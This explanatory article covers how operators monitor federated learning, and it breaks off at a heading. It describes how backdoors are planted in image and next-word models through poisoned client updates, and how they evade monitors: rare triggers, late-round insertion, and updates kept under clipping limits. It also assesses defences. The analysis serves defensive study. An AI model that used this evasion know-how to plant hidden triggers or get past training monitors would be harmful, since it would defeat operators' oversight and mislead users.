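# Monitoring the integrity of models trained by federated learning

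## How federated learning works and what its operator can see

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. These owners, called clients, may be people with phones or institutions such as hospitals and banks. A coordinating computer, the server, sends each client a copy of the model. The client trains that copy on its own data and sends back only the resulting change to the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phone keyboards and photo collections in mind. By 2019 Google was using it in its Gboard keyboard and Apple was using it to recognise "Hey Siri", while researchers had proposed or described uses in drug discovery, medical imaging and reinsurance.

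Keeping the training data on the clients protects them, but it also prevents the operator, the organisation that runs the server, from inspecting that data. A developer who finds a fault in an ordinary model can search the training data for mislabelled examples and train again. The operator of a federated system has to judge without the data whether the model has learned what it should have and nothing else. Accuracy on a test set is a poor guide to whether the model has learned something it should not have.

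### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, each of which *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides into five steps. First, the server selects some clients. If they are phones, it may consider only those that are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. Second, it sends them the current global model and a training program. Third, each client runs the program on its own data, usually making many small adjustments to the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output), each of which slightly reduces the model's errors. Fourth, the server combines what the clients return. Fifth, it applies the combined change to the global model.

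The usual rule for combining is federated averaging, which Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, still describe as the most widely used. Write $w_t$ for the global model's parameters at the start of round $t$, $S_t$ for the set of selected clients, and $n_k$ for the number of training examples that client $k$ holds. If local training takes the client's copy from $w_t$ to $w_{t+1}^k$, the client update is $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, and the new global model is

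$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\,\Delta_k .$$

A client with twice as many examples has twice the say. Suppose the model has only two parameters, now at 1.00 and 2.00, and three clients take part:

| Client | Examples | Share | Client update | Share × update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | (+0.40, −0.10) | (+0.04, −0.01) |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | (+0.20, 0.00) | (+0.06, 0.00) |
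| C | 600 | 0.6 | (−0.10, +0.20) | (−0.06, +0.12) |
| Total | 1,000 | 1.0 | | (+0.04, +0.11) |

The new parameters are 1.04 and 2.11. The updates from clients A and B raised the first parameter considerably and C's lowered it, but the average of the three changed it by only 0.04. Countless other combinations of three updates would have produced the same total, so nobody can work out the individual updates from the total.

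### Phones and institutions

The same formula serves two rather different settings. The typical figures below come from Avent and colleagues.

| | Phones | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | a million to ten billion devices, of which 50 to 5,000 train in a round | 2 to 100 |
| Participation | a fresh sample each round; a device will probably take part only once | the same clients, round after round |
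| Identity | the server cannot address a particular client | every client has a name |
| Reliability | 5% or more drop out during a round | few failures |

For monitoring, the most important feature of the second setting is its known and stable membership. If one hospital's updates have been about the same size for eighty rounds and the next is three times as large, the operator can compare it with the earlier ones and contact the hospital. The server has no such history for a phone, so it can only compare the phone's update with those of a few thousand other phones in a single round.

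Each member can also do more harm when there are few members. With equal weights, one bank in a group of ten contributes 10% of the average in every round, while one phone in a round of 5,000 contributes 0.02% and probably never takes part again.

### Poisoning, backdoors and drift

Poisoning means corrupting a model by manipulating either the training data or the updates that clients send. An attacker who manipulates data might relabel the photos on a device and then let the normal training program run. An attacker who controls the update can bypass the program and send any numbers they choose. Avent and colleagues conjecture that controlling the update is strictly more powerful, though they knew of no proof.

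Some poisoning ruins the model, and the drop in accuracy is easy to notice. A backdoor is harder to notice because the attacker trains the model to misbehave only on certain inputs. The feature that activates the backdoor is called the trigger. In an example from Avent and colleagues, the attacker adds a small visual mark to pictures of green cars and trains the model to label them as birds. The model then labels a green car as a bird whenever the picture has that mark. In a semantic backdoor, the trigger is a natural feature of the picture, so the attacker doesn't need to alter it. For example, the model might label every green car as a bird, with or without a mark.

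Two measurements separate ordinary performance from hidden behaviour. For a model $f$ and a test set $D$ of inputs $x$ with correct answers $y$,

$$\text{main-task accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of } (x,y) \in D \text{ with } f(x) = y}{|D|} .$$

For the second, let $T$ be a set of test inputs whose correct answer differs from the attacker's chosen output $y^*$, and let $\tau(x)$ be the input $x$ with the trigger in it:

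$$\text{backdoor success rate} = \frac{\text{number of } x \in T \text{ with } f(\tau(x)) = y^*}{|T|} .$$

For a semantic backdoor, $T$ contains inputs that already have the feature, and $\tau$ changes nothing.

A test set of 10,000 images might include 20 green cars. If a model that used to classify 9,200 images correctly, including all the green cars, now labels all 20 as birds, its backdoor success rate is 100%, but its main-task accuracy has fallen only from 92.0% to 91.8%. Accuracy might change that much between any two rounds of training.

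The operator can compute the first figure whenever it has labelled test data. It cannot compute the second, because only the attacker knows $\tau$ and $y^*$. Guessing the trigger is not much help either. Even if the operator knew that the trigger was a black-and-white patch of 3×3 pixels on a 32×32 image, it would have to try 460,800 candidates (900 positions times 512 patterns), and a real trigger may be a colour, a phrase or a kind of car. Researchers can report backdoor success rates because they planted the backdoors themselves. Their detection rates therefore describe attacks that somebody had already thought of.

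Faults can also occur without an attacker. Avent and colleagues mention bugs in the software that prepares data on the device, such as one that inverts the pixels of every image. The server has no direct way of seeing these bugs. Models are also subject to drift, a change over time in the data a model receives or in how it behaves. This can happen when keyboard users adopt new slang or a hospital buys a different scanner. Drift can also follow the time of day. The 2016 paper on federated averaging points out that speakers of American and British English plug in their phones at different hours, so the mix of clients changes through the day.

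Clients also differ at any given moment, and this may be the greatest difficulty for a monitor, because an unusual update could come from an attacker or simply from someone who types in Welsh. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues argue that uneven data makes poisoning easier, since an attacker can exploit updates that are already skewed, and that it also weakens the standard defences.

### What the privacy measures hide

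Keeping raw data on the device does not by itself keep it secret. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a keyboard model in which each word has at least one parameter of its own, and training changes that parameter only if the user has typed the word. Anyone who can read a client's update can therefore use its non-zero entries to list the user's recent words. Privacy engineers most want to hide these updates, which are also what someone monitoring the model would most like to inspect.

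Their answer is secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the client updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number; one adds it to its contribution and the other subtracts it. Take the first parameter from the example above and multiply each update by the client's number of examples: A has 40, B has 60 and C has −60. Let A and B agree on 17, A and C on 250, and B and C on 80. Then

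- A sends 40 + 17 + 250 = 307
- B sends 60 − 17 + 80 = 123
- C sends −60 − 250 − 80 = −390

The three messages add up to 40, the true total, and 40 divided by 1,000 examples gives the +0.04 in the table. The real protocol does this for every parameter and uses arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number, so each message on its own looks uniformly random.

If a client drops out halfway, the remaining masks no longer cancel. Clients therefore hold shares of one another's secrets, from which the server can rebuild the missing masks. *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies this rebuilding as the main obstacle to using the method with very many clients. Bonawitz and colleagues also gave each client a second, private mask so that the server could not expose a client's update by declaring the client missing. Honest clients never release the shares for both masks of the same client. This matters for monitoring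 because an operator who becomes suspicious of one client cannot later unmask its update.

The basic protocol also does not check the values it adds up. Its security analysis assumes that clients follow the rules and that the server may not, and a poisoned value is added like any other. Cryptographic proofs can show that a hidden update stays within a permitted size, but Avent and colleagues regarded efficient ones as unfinished research. They also noted that many robust alternatives to averaging, which limit the influence of extreme updates, need operations other than addition, while secure aggregation was designed for sums.

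Differential privacy works on the result. It guarantees that the model reveals little about any one client, and McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, obtain it in two moves. The first is clipping, which shortens any update longer than a limit $S$:

$$\text{clip}(\Delta) = \Delta \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{S}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}\right),$$

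where $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ is the update's length. If client A above exaggerates its update tenfold and sends (4.0, −1.0), whose length is 4.12, a limit of 0.5 cuts it to (0.49, −0.12), hardly more than the honest (0.40, −0.10). The second move adds random Gaussian noise to the average. The formal promise, with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, is that adding or removing all of one user's data raises the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus $\delta$.

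The 2017 experiments give a sense of scale. In one run on 763,430 users, the limit was 15, about 5,000 users took part in each round, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.003 on every parameter. If all users count equally, one of them can shift the average by a distance of at most 15/5,000, which is also 0.003. The noise on each single parameter is thus as large as the biggest move that a user's whole update could make, and an observer of the new model has little hope of picking that user out. Accuracy stayed at about 17.5%, level with training without noise, for roughly sixty times the computation. (The formal bound is looser than this suggests: at the run's $\varepsilon$ of 4.6 the factor is about 100.)

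Differential privacy limits every client's influence on the model, including an attacker's. Avent and colleagues report that it had early success against backdoors, but that a later attack got past it with triggers drawn from rare inputs. The protection weakens quickly as more clients collude. What the server can see also depends on who adds the noise. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes deployed systems in which the server adds it, so the server still handles the noise-free total. If the clients add the noise themselves, there is no noise-free total to examine.

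A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area of a computer that can prove which code it runs and hides its data from the operator. Daly and colleagues proposed a design in which devices encrypt what they upload and release it only to programs on an approved list. This could hide more from the operator than secure aggregation does. However, a checking program inside the isolated area might still examine every update and release only a verdict. The operator would have to get that program approved before the data arrived, and could not devise new checks on the data afterwards.

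### Four places to observe from

Individual client updates give the operator the most information. Their size, direction and similarity to one another may reveal an outlier, which the operator can trace to a client if clients are identified. But Avent and colleagues cite an attack that planted a backdoor through 10% of the devices while the server was running anomaly detectors. Secure aggregation completely hides individual updates from the operator, and so does a trusted execution environment unless it contains an approved check.

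Secure aggregation still lets the operator see the combined global model. The operator gets a new version after every round and can run any test on it, as often as it likes, without reducing the clients' privacy. However, it cannot tell from a bad model which client spoiled it. Noise from differential privacy also makes small differences between versions harder to detect. Only a design like that of Daly and colleagues, which can withhold everything except the differentially private result, would prevent the operator from seeing the intermediate models.

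Federated learning keeps clients' data out of the operator's reach, but the operator can send the model to the clients for testing. In federated evaluation, clients test the model on their own data, and the operator receives only their combined scores. This is the only way to learn how the model performs on real inputs before release, including kinds of input missing from the operator's own test sets. However, combined scores can hide a failure that affects few clients. If the model fails completely for 1% of clients and is unchanged for the rest, average accuracy drops by about one percentage point. Noise may hide that drop, secure aggregation conceals which clients were affected, and a dishonest client can report any score.

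Finally, the operator can observe the model in use, but only once it is released, because phones do not show users the partly trained model during training. At release, operators commonly give the new version to some devices and the old version to others and compare the two. Users' corrections, complaints and abandoned suggestions reveal effects that the operator did not test for, though harm may already have begun. When the model runs on the device, its inputs and outputs also stay there, and the operator receives aggregate counts, often protected by the same secure aggregation and noise used in training.

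From these positions an operator can look for three kinds of signal. The first is a sudden change that training does not explain, such as a jump in errors or a shift in the answers to a probe set (a fixed collection of inputs run on every new version) when neither the training settings nor the mix of clients has changed. The second is backdoor-like behaviour, such as when the same tiny alteration makes the model give one answer to inputs of every kind. An operator may be able to recognise this without knowing the trigger. The third is gradual drift, and whether an operator detects it depends on which earlier version the model is compared with. A model that loses a tenth of a point of accuracy per round has lost ten points after a hundred rounds, but an alarm set to go off when accuracy drops one point from the previous version would never be triggered.

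## When accuracy stays level: the 2018 Cornell experiments

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues at Cornell Tech were the first to show clearly that a federated model can acquire a backdoor while its accuracy stays level. They simulated the training of two models, with a few clients sending manipulated updates. After each round, they recorded accuracy on the main task and also the backdoor's success rate, which the operator of a real system would not have had.

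### What a dashboard would have shown

One model sorted the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard research collection, into ten classes such as cars and birds. The 50,000 training photographs were divided unevenly among 100 clients, ten of which trained in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds: green cars (30 photographs in the collection), cars with racing stripes (21), or cars in front of a striped wall (12).

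The other model predicted the next word of a sentence. Its clients were 83,293 Reddit users with about 247 posts each, and 100 of them trained in each round. The trigger was the beginning of a sentence. The attacker wanted the model to suggest "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is" and "Bing" after "search online using". These are semantic backdoors, so anyone who typed those words would get the attacker's suggestion.

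In the basic experiment, one malicious client took part in one round, with five clean rounds before it and 95 after.

| | Photographs | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in total / per round | 100 / 10 | 83,293 / 100 |
| Main-task accuracy after the attack | not affected | not affected |
| Backdoor success rate right after the attack | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Backdoor success rate later | dips, recovers, then declines | declines gradually |

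Bagdasaryan and colleagues give no before-and-after accuracy figures for these runs, but they do report the change in accuracy for a harder test, in which a single update carried ten sentence backdoors. All ten reached a success rate of at least 90%. Accuracy fell by less than 1%, which the researchers call negligible compared with its usual fluctuation, so an operator watching the accuracy chart would have had no reason to stop the training.

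In the photograph model, the backdoor's success rate fell soon after the attack and then rose again, although the attacker had done nothing more. Honest clients' updates first moved the model away from the attacker's version and later brought it back to one that also contained the backdoor. Someone who tested the model after a suspicious round could have got a falsely reassuring result during this dip.

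How long a backdoor lasted depended on how often honest clients updated the same parameters. One of the weakest, which completed "like driving" with "Jeep", still worked more than 20 rounds later. Backdoors that used rarer sentences lasted longer. In the word model, 94% of the parameters belong to individual words, and a client changes only those for words in its own posts, so few clients change what the model has learned about an unusual phrase. Backdoors planted in the earliest rounds faded quickly, while those planted after round 1,000 of 10,000 tended to last. Backdoors therefore survive best once accuracy has levelled off, which is when an operator expects the least trouble.

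An attacker who controls several clients gets more chances to insert a backdoor. With 8 malicious clients among 83,293, the backdoor in the word-prediction model had an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. The server picks 100 clients per round, so it can be expected to pick a malicious one only about once in those 100 rounds. An average that high therefore depends on the backdoor surviving long after it is inserted. The model's ordinary accuracy peaks at about 20%, so it completed the attacker's sentence more reliably than it completed most others. Attackers who altered only their training data needed far more clients for a similar effect: 400 according to the paper's introduction, or about 2,000 (2.5% of all clients) according to its results section.

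The researchers measured these success rates under conditions that favoured the attacker. For the photographs, they tested the attack on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three pictures, and only the attacker had training pictures with the trigger. They say that the attack still works if honest clients have similar pictures, but that its effect fades faster. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) add that the malicious clients in the Cornell work shared one dataset, and they found that this choice greatly affects how well such attacks work and how long they last. They also found programming errors in several later attack studies, and fixing one of these errors made that study's attack much weaker.

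### The arithmetic of a rare trigger

If a trigger occurs in a share $p$ of ordinary inputs and the backdoor changes nothing else, the model's accuracy can fall by at most $p$. It falls that far only if the model used to get all of those inputs right and now gets them all wrong. With a trigger in 0.1% of inputs, the largest possible fall is 0.1 percentage points. Green cars are rarer than that, appearing in 30 of at least 50,000 pictures, or at most 0.06%.

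Every accuracy figure also has a sampling error, because a different test set would have given a slightly different result. For a model with accuracy $a$ on $n$ test items, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{10{,}000}} = 0.003,$$

or 0.3 points for a model that gets 90% of 10,000 items right. This is three times the largest fall that the backdoor can cause. If the operator tests the old and the new model on separate sets of 10,000, the standard error of the difference is larger still, at 0.42 points. Each set would need about 720,000 items before a fall of 0.1 points equalled two standard errors.

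Testing both models on the same items is much better, because an item that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so most of the random variation cancels out. Only items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the change in accuracy. Let $b$ be the number that only the old model gets right, and $c$ the number that only the new model gets right. Accuracy changes by $(c-b)/n$. If the two models are equally good, each of these items is equally likely to fall in either group, and the standard error of the change is about $\sqrt{b+c}/n$.

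If a backdoor spoils 10 of 10,000 test items and nothing else in the model has changed, then $b=10$ and $c=0$. The operator would notice, because the chance that all ten changes are for the worse by luck is 1 in 1,024. But a round of training always changes other answers too. If it corrects 100 answers and spoils another 100, the backdoor raises $b$ to 110, and the difference of 10 is less than its standard error of $\sqrt{210}$, or 14.5 items.

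| How the operator compares the two models | Standard error (points) | A fall of 0.1 points, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test sets of 10,000 items | 0.42 | 0.2 |
| Same 10,000 items, with 200 other answers changed by training | 0.14 | 0.7 |
| Same 10,000 items, with no other answers changed | 0.03 | 3.2 |

Comparing the models on the same items also gives the operator a list of the changed answers. If ten of the 110 newly wrong answers are cars labelled as birds, a mistake the old model hardly ever made, the pattern may stand out even though the total doesn't. BaFFLe, a later detection method, relies on counting errors by class in this way.

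None of this helps if the test set contains no example of the trigger. If one input in 100,000 contains the trigger, a test set of 10,000 items has a 90% chance of including no examples of it, and the operator would need about 300,000 items for a 95% chance of including at least one. The Cornell researchers tested their word model on 5,034 Reddit posts, and probably few of them mentioned pasta from Astoria. If the trigger is an artificial mark that never occurs in ordinary inputs, no number of ordinary test items is enough. The operator then has to search the model for triggers, as Neural Cleanse and later scanners do, or examine what the clients send.

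Client updates are hard to judge even when secure aggregation doesn't hide them. A monitor could reject any client whose locally trained model does badly on a test set. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this idea on the photograph task over 100 rounds, starting when the global model already had an accuracy of 91%. Of the 100 clients, 28 sent in at least one model with an accuracy of 10%, which is what guessing among ten classes would achieve. These clients were honest, but their data was lopsided. Excluding them would have removed more than a quarter of the participants and, the researchers say, produced a poor global model.

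### How many clients can an attacker control?

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, is the strongest challenge to the practical importance of such attacks. It argues that research on poisoning assumed implausibly powerful attackers. Some studies of attacks let the attacker control up to 25% of clients, and some studies of defences up to 50%. For a keyboard with a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones.

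They proposed much lower limits on the share of clients an attacker could compromise in systems that train on phones. An attacker who only corrupts data might reach 0.1% of clients. One who manipulates updates has to break into each device and stay there undetected, and might reach 0.01%. These numbers come from surveys of the field and discussions with specialists, not from a count of real attacks. Both this study and the Cornell one are simulations on research datasets, so neither shows how often anyone attacks a deployed federated model.

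Shejwalkar and colleagues then measured how far attackers within those ceilings could lower a model's overall accuracy. Under plain averaging, their photograph classifier fell from 86.6% to 85.1% with corrupted data and to 82.9% with manipulated updates. A model trained on purchase records lost only 0.1 points to corrupted data but 9 points to manipulated updates. These figures come from the paper's introduction. The results section describes the losses as very low throughout and gives a loss of about 2 points from manipulated updates on a handwriting task, compared with 10 in the introduction. Clipping the updates reduced the loss to less than one point in most settings, even with as many as 1% of clients compromised. When 0.1% of clients manipulated their updates over 5,000 rounds, the loss still stayed below 5 points.

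The main reason is that the server samples only some of the clients in each round. If one client in 10,000 is malicious and 50 take part in each round, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker, and updates from honest clients can undo the damage in between.

This only partly answers the Cornell result, because the study deliberately excludes backdoors and deals with attacks on overall accuracy. The Cornell backdoor reached 50% with eight clients out of 83,293, or 0.0096% of the total, which is just below the maximum share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for manipulated updates. A backdoor tied to a rare sentence can survive the long intervals between malicious rounds because honest clients' updates hardly counteract it, whereas an attack on overall accuracy has to undo what those clients teach the model in every round.

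The ceilings are also less reassuring in absolute numbers. On a billion phones, 0.01% is 100,000 devices. At about $25 per phone, the price Shejwalkar and colleagues mention, the hardware would cost $2.5 million. They rightly point out that the attacker would also have to evade malware detection and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the training software, and that criminals with such access could earn more from bank fraud or ransomware. These are good reasons to expect few attackers who are after money, but they apply less to an attacker who wants a particular false answer and is willing to pay for it.

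Shejwalkar and colleagues found corrupted data completely ineffective against groups of institutions. They did not test manipulated updates in this setting, because they consider it unlikely that anyone would break into a professionally run bank or hospital for long enough, or that a member would risk its contract by cheating. The argument is plausible, but if it is wrong, the operator has less room for error than with phones, because each member strongly influences every round.

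They also observe that if a poisoning attack like theirs keeps a model at 80% accuracy when it could have reached 85%, the operator may never find out, because nobody has measured what the unpoisoned model would have achieved. A level accuracy curve can therefore hide general damage as well as a backdoor, if the attack began early enough.

### What clipping and noise do to a backdoor

Clipping should also help against backdoors, because it shrinks large updates. One client's update normally has little effect on the average, so an attacker who wants to succeed in a single round has to send an unusually large one. The Cornell researchers tested clipping with 1,000 clients per round and a limit of 15, the same limit McMahan and colleagues had used for their private language model. Five of the ten sentence backdoors needed updates above that limit. The attack still worked for some of the others,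 but the attacker needed at least 5% of the clients in the round, or 50 clients instead of one.

If at most 0.01% of clients are attackers, a round of 1,000 clients contains 0.1 attackers on average, and having 50 in the same round is practically impossible. Clipping and random sampling together therefore look like a strong defence against this kind of attack. But the Cornell test covered only a single round of attack, so it did not measure what a few clients could achieve by sending updates below the clipping limit over many rounds.

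Noise was less effective than clipping. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 on every parameter, about thirty times the level in McMahan and colleagues' run, the backdoor still had a success rate of 25%. Settings strict enough to stop the attack also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. Replacing the average with a median, which ignores extreme values, lowered the word model's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even without an attack.

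Clipping looks less effective in more recent measurements. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 defences against 15 attacks under uniform conditions. The table gives their averages over seven attacks, six of which plant backdoors, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Defence | Digits: accuracy | Digits: attack success | Photographs: accuracy | Photographs: attack success |
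|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 89.6% | 76.7% | 64.2% | 57.9% |
| Clipping each client update | 91.5% | 75.6% | 70.8% | 54.5% |
| Clipping the global model and adding noise (CRFL) | 88.3% | 76.0% | 53.9% | 63.4% |
| Discarding outlying updates, then clipping and adding noise (FLAME) | 95.3% | 22.2% | 67.8% | 17.9% |

Clipping alone barely reduced the attackers' success. CRFL lowered accuracy on the photographs by ten points and didn't reduce the attackers' success there. Only FLAME made the attacks substantially less successful, but it first compares the directions of the individual client updates, which secure aggregation would hide from the server. These tests were much harsher than anything Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. In some, 4 of the 20 clients were malicious. The results show that clipping fails when attackers are numerous, which is consistent with the finding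 that it works well when they are very rare.

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the failure in *Hammer and Anvil*. A limit on each update stops an attacker from gaining by exceeding it. But the server has to let some changes through for the model to learn, and a backdoor update close enough to the honest ones will pass with them. They recommend following the limit with a second defence, in which the server trains the global model a little further on a small set of clean data to remove weakly planted backdoors. Their best combinations withstood every attack they tried. This defence requires the server to have trustworthy data of its own, which Dao and colleagues consider contrary to the purpose of federated learning.

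Noise may reduce performance more in language models. In experiments with question-answering models, *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) combined clipping with the largest amount of noise at which training remained stable. Ordinary performance dropped substantially, and the backdoor still worked 100% of the time. The attacker in that study was the server, so the result is little evidence of how noise would affect a malicious client, but it does show how little noise such a model can tolerate. According to *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026), noise makes backdoors less effective but may also obscure the statistical traces that a detector would use to recognise a poisoned update.

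## What a large deployment watches: Google's keyboard models

Google's engineers have described in some detail how they monitor federated training on real phones. In 2019 they mostly monitored whether the phones and servers were working properly. Their information about the model's behaviour came from scores computed on phones and from trial releases, neither of which is well suited to finding a backdoor.

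### Logs from phones and servers

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that then served about 10 million active Android phones a day. The engineers could not look inside those phones, so each phone sent a log of the state it was in when training started, how often and how long it trained, how much memory it used, any errors, and its hardware and software versions. The servers recorded how many phones they accepted and turned away, how long each phase of a round took and how much data moved. Engineers viewed the combined figures on dashboards, and automatic monitors raised an alert when a figure differed substantially from its usual pattern. The paper doesn't give the alert thresholds or the number of false alerts.

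Each phone also reported every step it completed in a round. This helped the engineers to locate faults: an error during the upload suggests a network problem, while an error straight after training starts suggests a problem with the model. For one group of phones, the sessions looked like this:

| What the phone did | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and uploaded its result | 1,116,401 | 75% |
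| Trained, but uploaded too late to count | 327,478 | 22% |
| Stopped before finishing | 29,771 | 2% |

The engineers planned for the 22%. The server typically invites 130% of the phones it needs and stops the round once enough have replied. If it needs 100 phones and invites 130, then 30 of them, or 23%, are surplus. In their 2024 review of Google's experience, Daly and colleagues write that engineers generally have trouble telling which errors indicate a real fault. Timeouts and minimum numbers of participants make computations fail in normal operation, so a whole class of errors may be harmless.

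The logs repeatedly revealed real faults. Bonawitz and colleagues report, for example, that phones were training when they shouldn't have been and that far more phones than expected were dropping out of rounds. They don't say what caused either fault or how high the dropout rate rose. Normally 6% to 10% of phones drop out, with more dropping out during the day, when people pick up their phones. Training while a phone was unplugged or off wi-fi could have drained its battery or used up its owner's mobile data. An accuracy chart probably wouldn't have shown either fault. However, if a phone trains on poisoned data at the right time and uploads its result promptly, its log looks normal.

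The system also kept little evidence for later investigation. The server added up the updates in memory and stored nothing until it had the round's total. This prevented anyone from stealing individual updates from stored logs, but an engineer who later became suspicious of a round could examine only the total.

When secure aggregation was on, the server ran it separately on groups of at most a few hundred phones, then added the group totals without encryption. A monitor could in principle have compared those totals, but Bonawitz and colleagues don't mention such a comparison, and one attacker's update would be much less conspicuous in a group total than on its own.

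### Checks before and during training

The server accepted a new training task only if it met four conditions:

- The engineers had built it from code that colleagues had reviewed and that others could audit.
- It passed its own tests in a simulation.
- Its use of memory and other resources during testing stayed within a safe range.
- It passed those tests on every version of the training software that it claimed to support.

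These checks protect phones from faulty code. They cannot show what the model will learn from users' data, because the tests use substitute data, such as Wikipedia text, instead of what people type.

Once training started, the server stored the new global model after every round, along with a summary of the measurements phones had reported. The summary included averages and approximate order statistics, such as the median. Order statistics can reveal poor performance on a minority of phones that an average would hide. If the model becomes useless for one phone in ten and stays the same for the rest, the median score barely changes, but the fifth-percentile score drops sharply.

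### Testing the model on users' phones

The same system could send out tasks for federated evaluation, which tested a model on data that the phones had kept out of training. In *Applied Federated Learning*, Yang, Andrew and colleagues (2018) ran such tasks while training a small Gboard model that decided whether to offer a web search when somebody typed, for instance, "Let's eat at Charlie's". Each phone recorded whether its user tapped or ignored the suggestion, and this record served as the correct answer.

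The model's loss, a measure of its errors, rose every day and fell every night because the mix of phones changed, not because the model got worse. The engineers had meant to train on phones in the United States and Canada, most of which charge overnight. During the North American day, many of the available phones were in and around India, where it was evening. They were included because their language was set to American English, a common default there. A simple alarm could have flagged the daily change in loss as damage to the model, when the real fault was in the selection of phones. Google corrected the selection in later versions of the system.

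One way to separate a change in the model from a change in the phones is to test two versions on the same phones. Apple's system, described by Paulik, Seigel and colleagues (2021) in *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization*, let a phone run both the existing version and a modified one on its stored data and return a score for each. Because each phone holds little data, and that data differs from other phones' data, the researchers consider results meaningful only when combined across many phones.

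An average can still hide harm to a minority of users. In *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization*, Wang, Mathews and colleagues (2019) extended Google's system to test models adapted to individual users. They found that a significant fraction of users benefited, but they also wanted to make sure that the adaptation did not harm others.

A score also requires a correct answer to compare with. This is easy to get for app suggestions, because the phone can record which app the user opened, but harder for speech recognition. Paulik and colleagues point out that users' corrections would mainly cover the errors users noticed, and that ratings would vary from person to person. For one application, they used the recogniser's own confidence instead.

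Neither kind of answer is reliable against a backdoor. An attacker can train a model to be confident in the wrong output. If the correct answer comes from what users tap, the phone records a success whenever someone accepts a suggestion the attacker planted.

Yang and colleagues acknowledged that engineers can't learn everything from scores that they could from looking at examples, so they also inspected the model's parameters. Their model was a logistic regression, in which each parameter is the weight of one feature, such as the hour of the day. They checked that the weights for different kinds of query made sense, that weights tended to change smoothly from one range of a feature to the next, and that more common features had larger weights. Based on these checks, they judged the model good enough to try on users. Nobody could do the same for Gboard's next-word model, a neural network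 with about 1.4 million parameters, most of which have no such plain meaning.

### Releasing to some users first

Google then gave the new model to some users, kept others on the old one and compared the two groups. Bonawitz and colleagues relied on this comparison to catch models made worse by bias in which phones took part or by other causes. They had not seen such a problem in practice. Apple's product teams also commonly ran such trials before full release.

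In a 2026 trial, Google's engineers compared a new English Gboard model with the old one, with 3.5 million devices in each group. They found no meaningful difference in typing speed or in how often people changed the keyboard's suggestions.

A trial of this size can detect a small general decline well. If typing speeds vary between users with a standard deviation of 10 words a minute, and each group has 3.5 million users, the standard error of the difference between the group averages is about 0.008 words a minute. But if a backdoor slows 350 users in one group by one word a minute, that group's average falls by only 0.0001 words a minute, about 1/75 of the standard error. Larger groups would not help much, and all 350 people would already have the faulty model.

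### The system of September 2026

Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe a new system that Google already uses for Gboard. Phones no longer train the model. They upload their training data in encrypted form, and Google's servers train on it inside trusted execution environments, which keep it hidden from the operator. The process works as follows:

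1. Google writes the training program in Python and places it in an access policy, together with digital fingerprints of the software allowed to run it. It records the policy in a public log that is designed to reveal any later alteration.
2. A phone selects the data for the task. It checks that the policy is in the log, and so is the software of the service that holds the decryption keys. That service itself runs in trusted execution environments.
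3. The phone encrypts its data with a key from that service, binds the data to the policy and uploads it.
4. A server that wants to process the data has to prove which software it is running. The service gives it a decryption key only if the software matches the policy.
5. The program trains the model, sharing the work among several protected machines if necessary, and releases only the results that its code specifies. For Gboard these are models trained with differential privacy.

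The operator that starts this program can see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round, but not what they contain. It also sees any settings it supplies and whatever the program releases. It never sees the phones' data or their individual updates.

The program therefore determines how much of the training the operator can follow. In an example from Daly and colleagues, a program trains for 1,000 rounds and releases the model after every tenth. The operator could run any test on those 100 versions but could trace a sudden change only to a span of ten rounds. The decryption keys also expire, after 30 days in another of their examples, so the operator cannot go back to the data months later to find out what went wrong.

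The new system should reduce false alarms caused by the time of day. The program chooses from data that has already arrived, so the mix of phones no longer depends on which ones are charging at that hour, and the daily cycle that Yang and colleagues saw should disappear. More phones also take part. For a Japanese model, the old system used 8.5 million of 35.5 million available devices over 38 days, while the new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

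The design may also hinder attackers, although Daly and colleagues don't claim this. A modified phone could send any update in the old system, but here the published program computes the updates, so the attacker controls only the data. In the Cornell experiments, attackers who controlled only the data needed far more clients.

An attacker also gains less by leaving phones on the charger all day. The old system was more likely to choose phones that were often available, whereas the new one uses every upload about equally often. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, the maximum number of rounds in which one device could take part fell from eight to three.

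### What attestation proves

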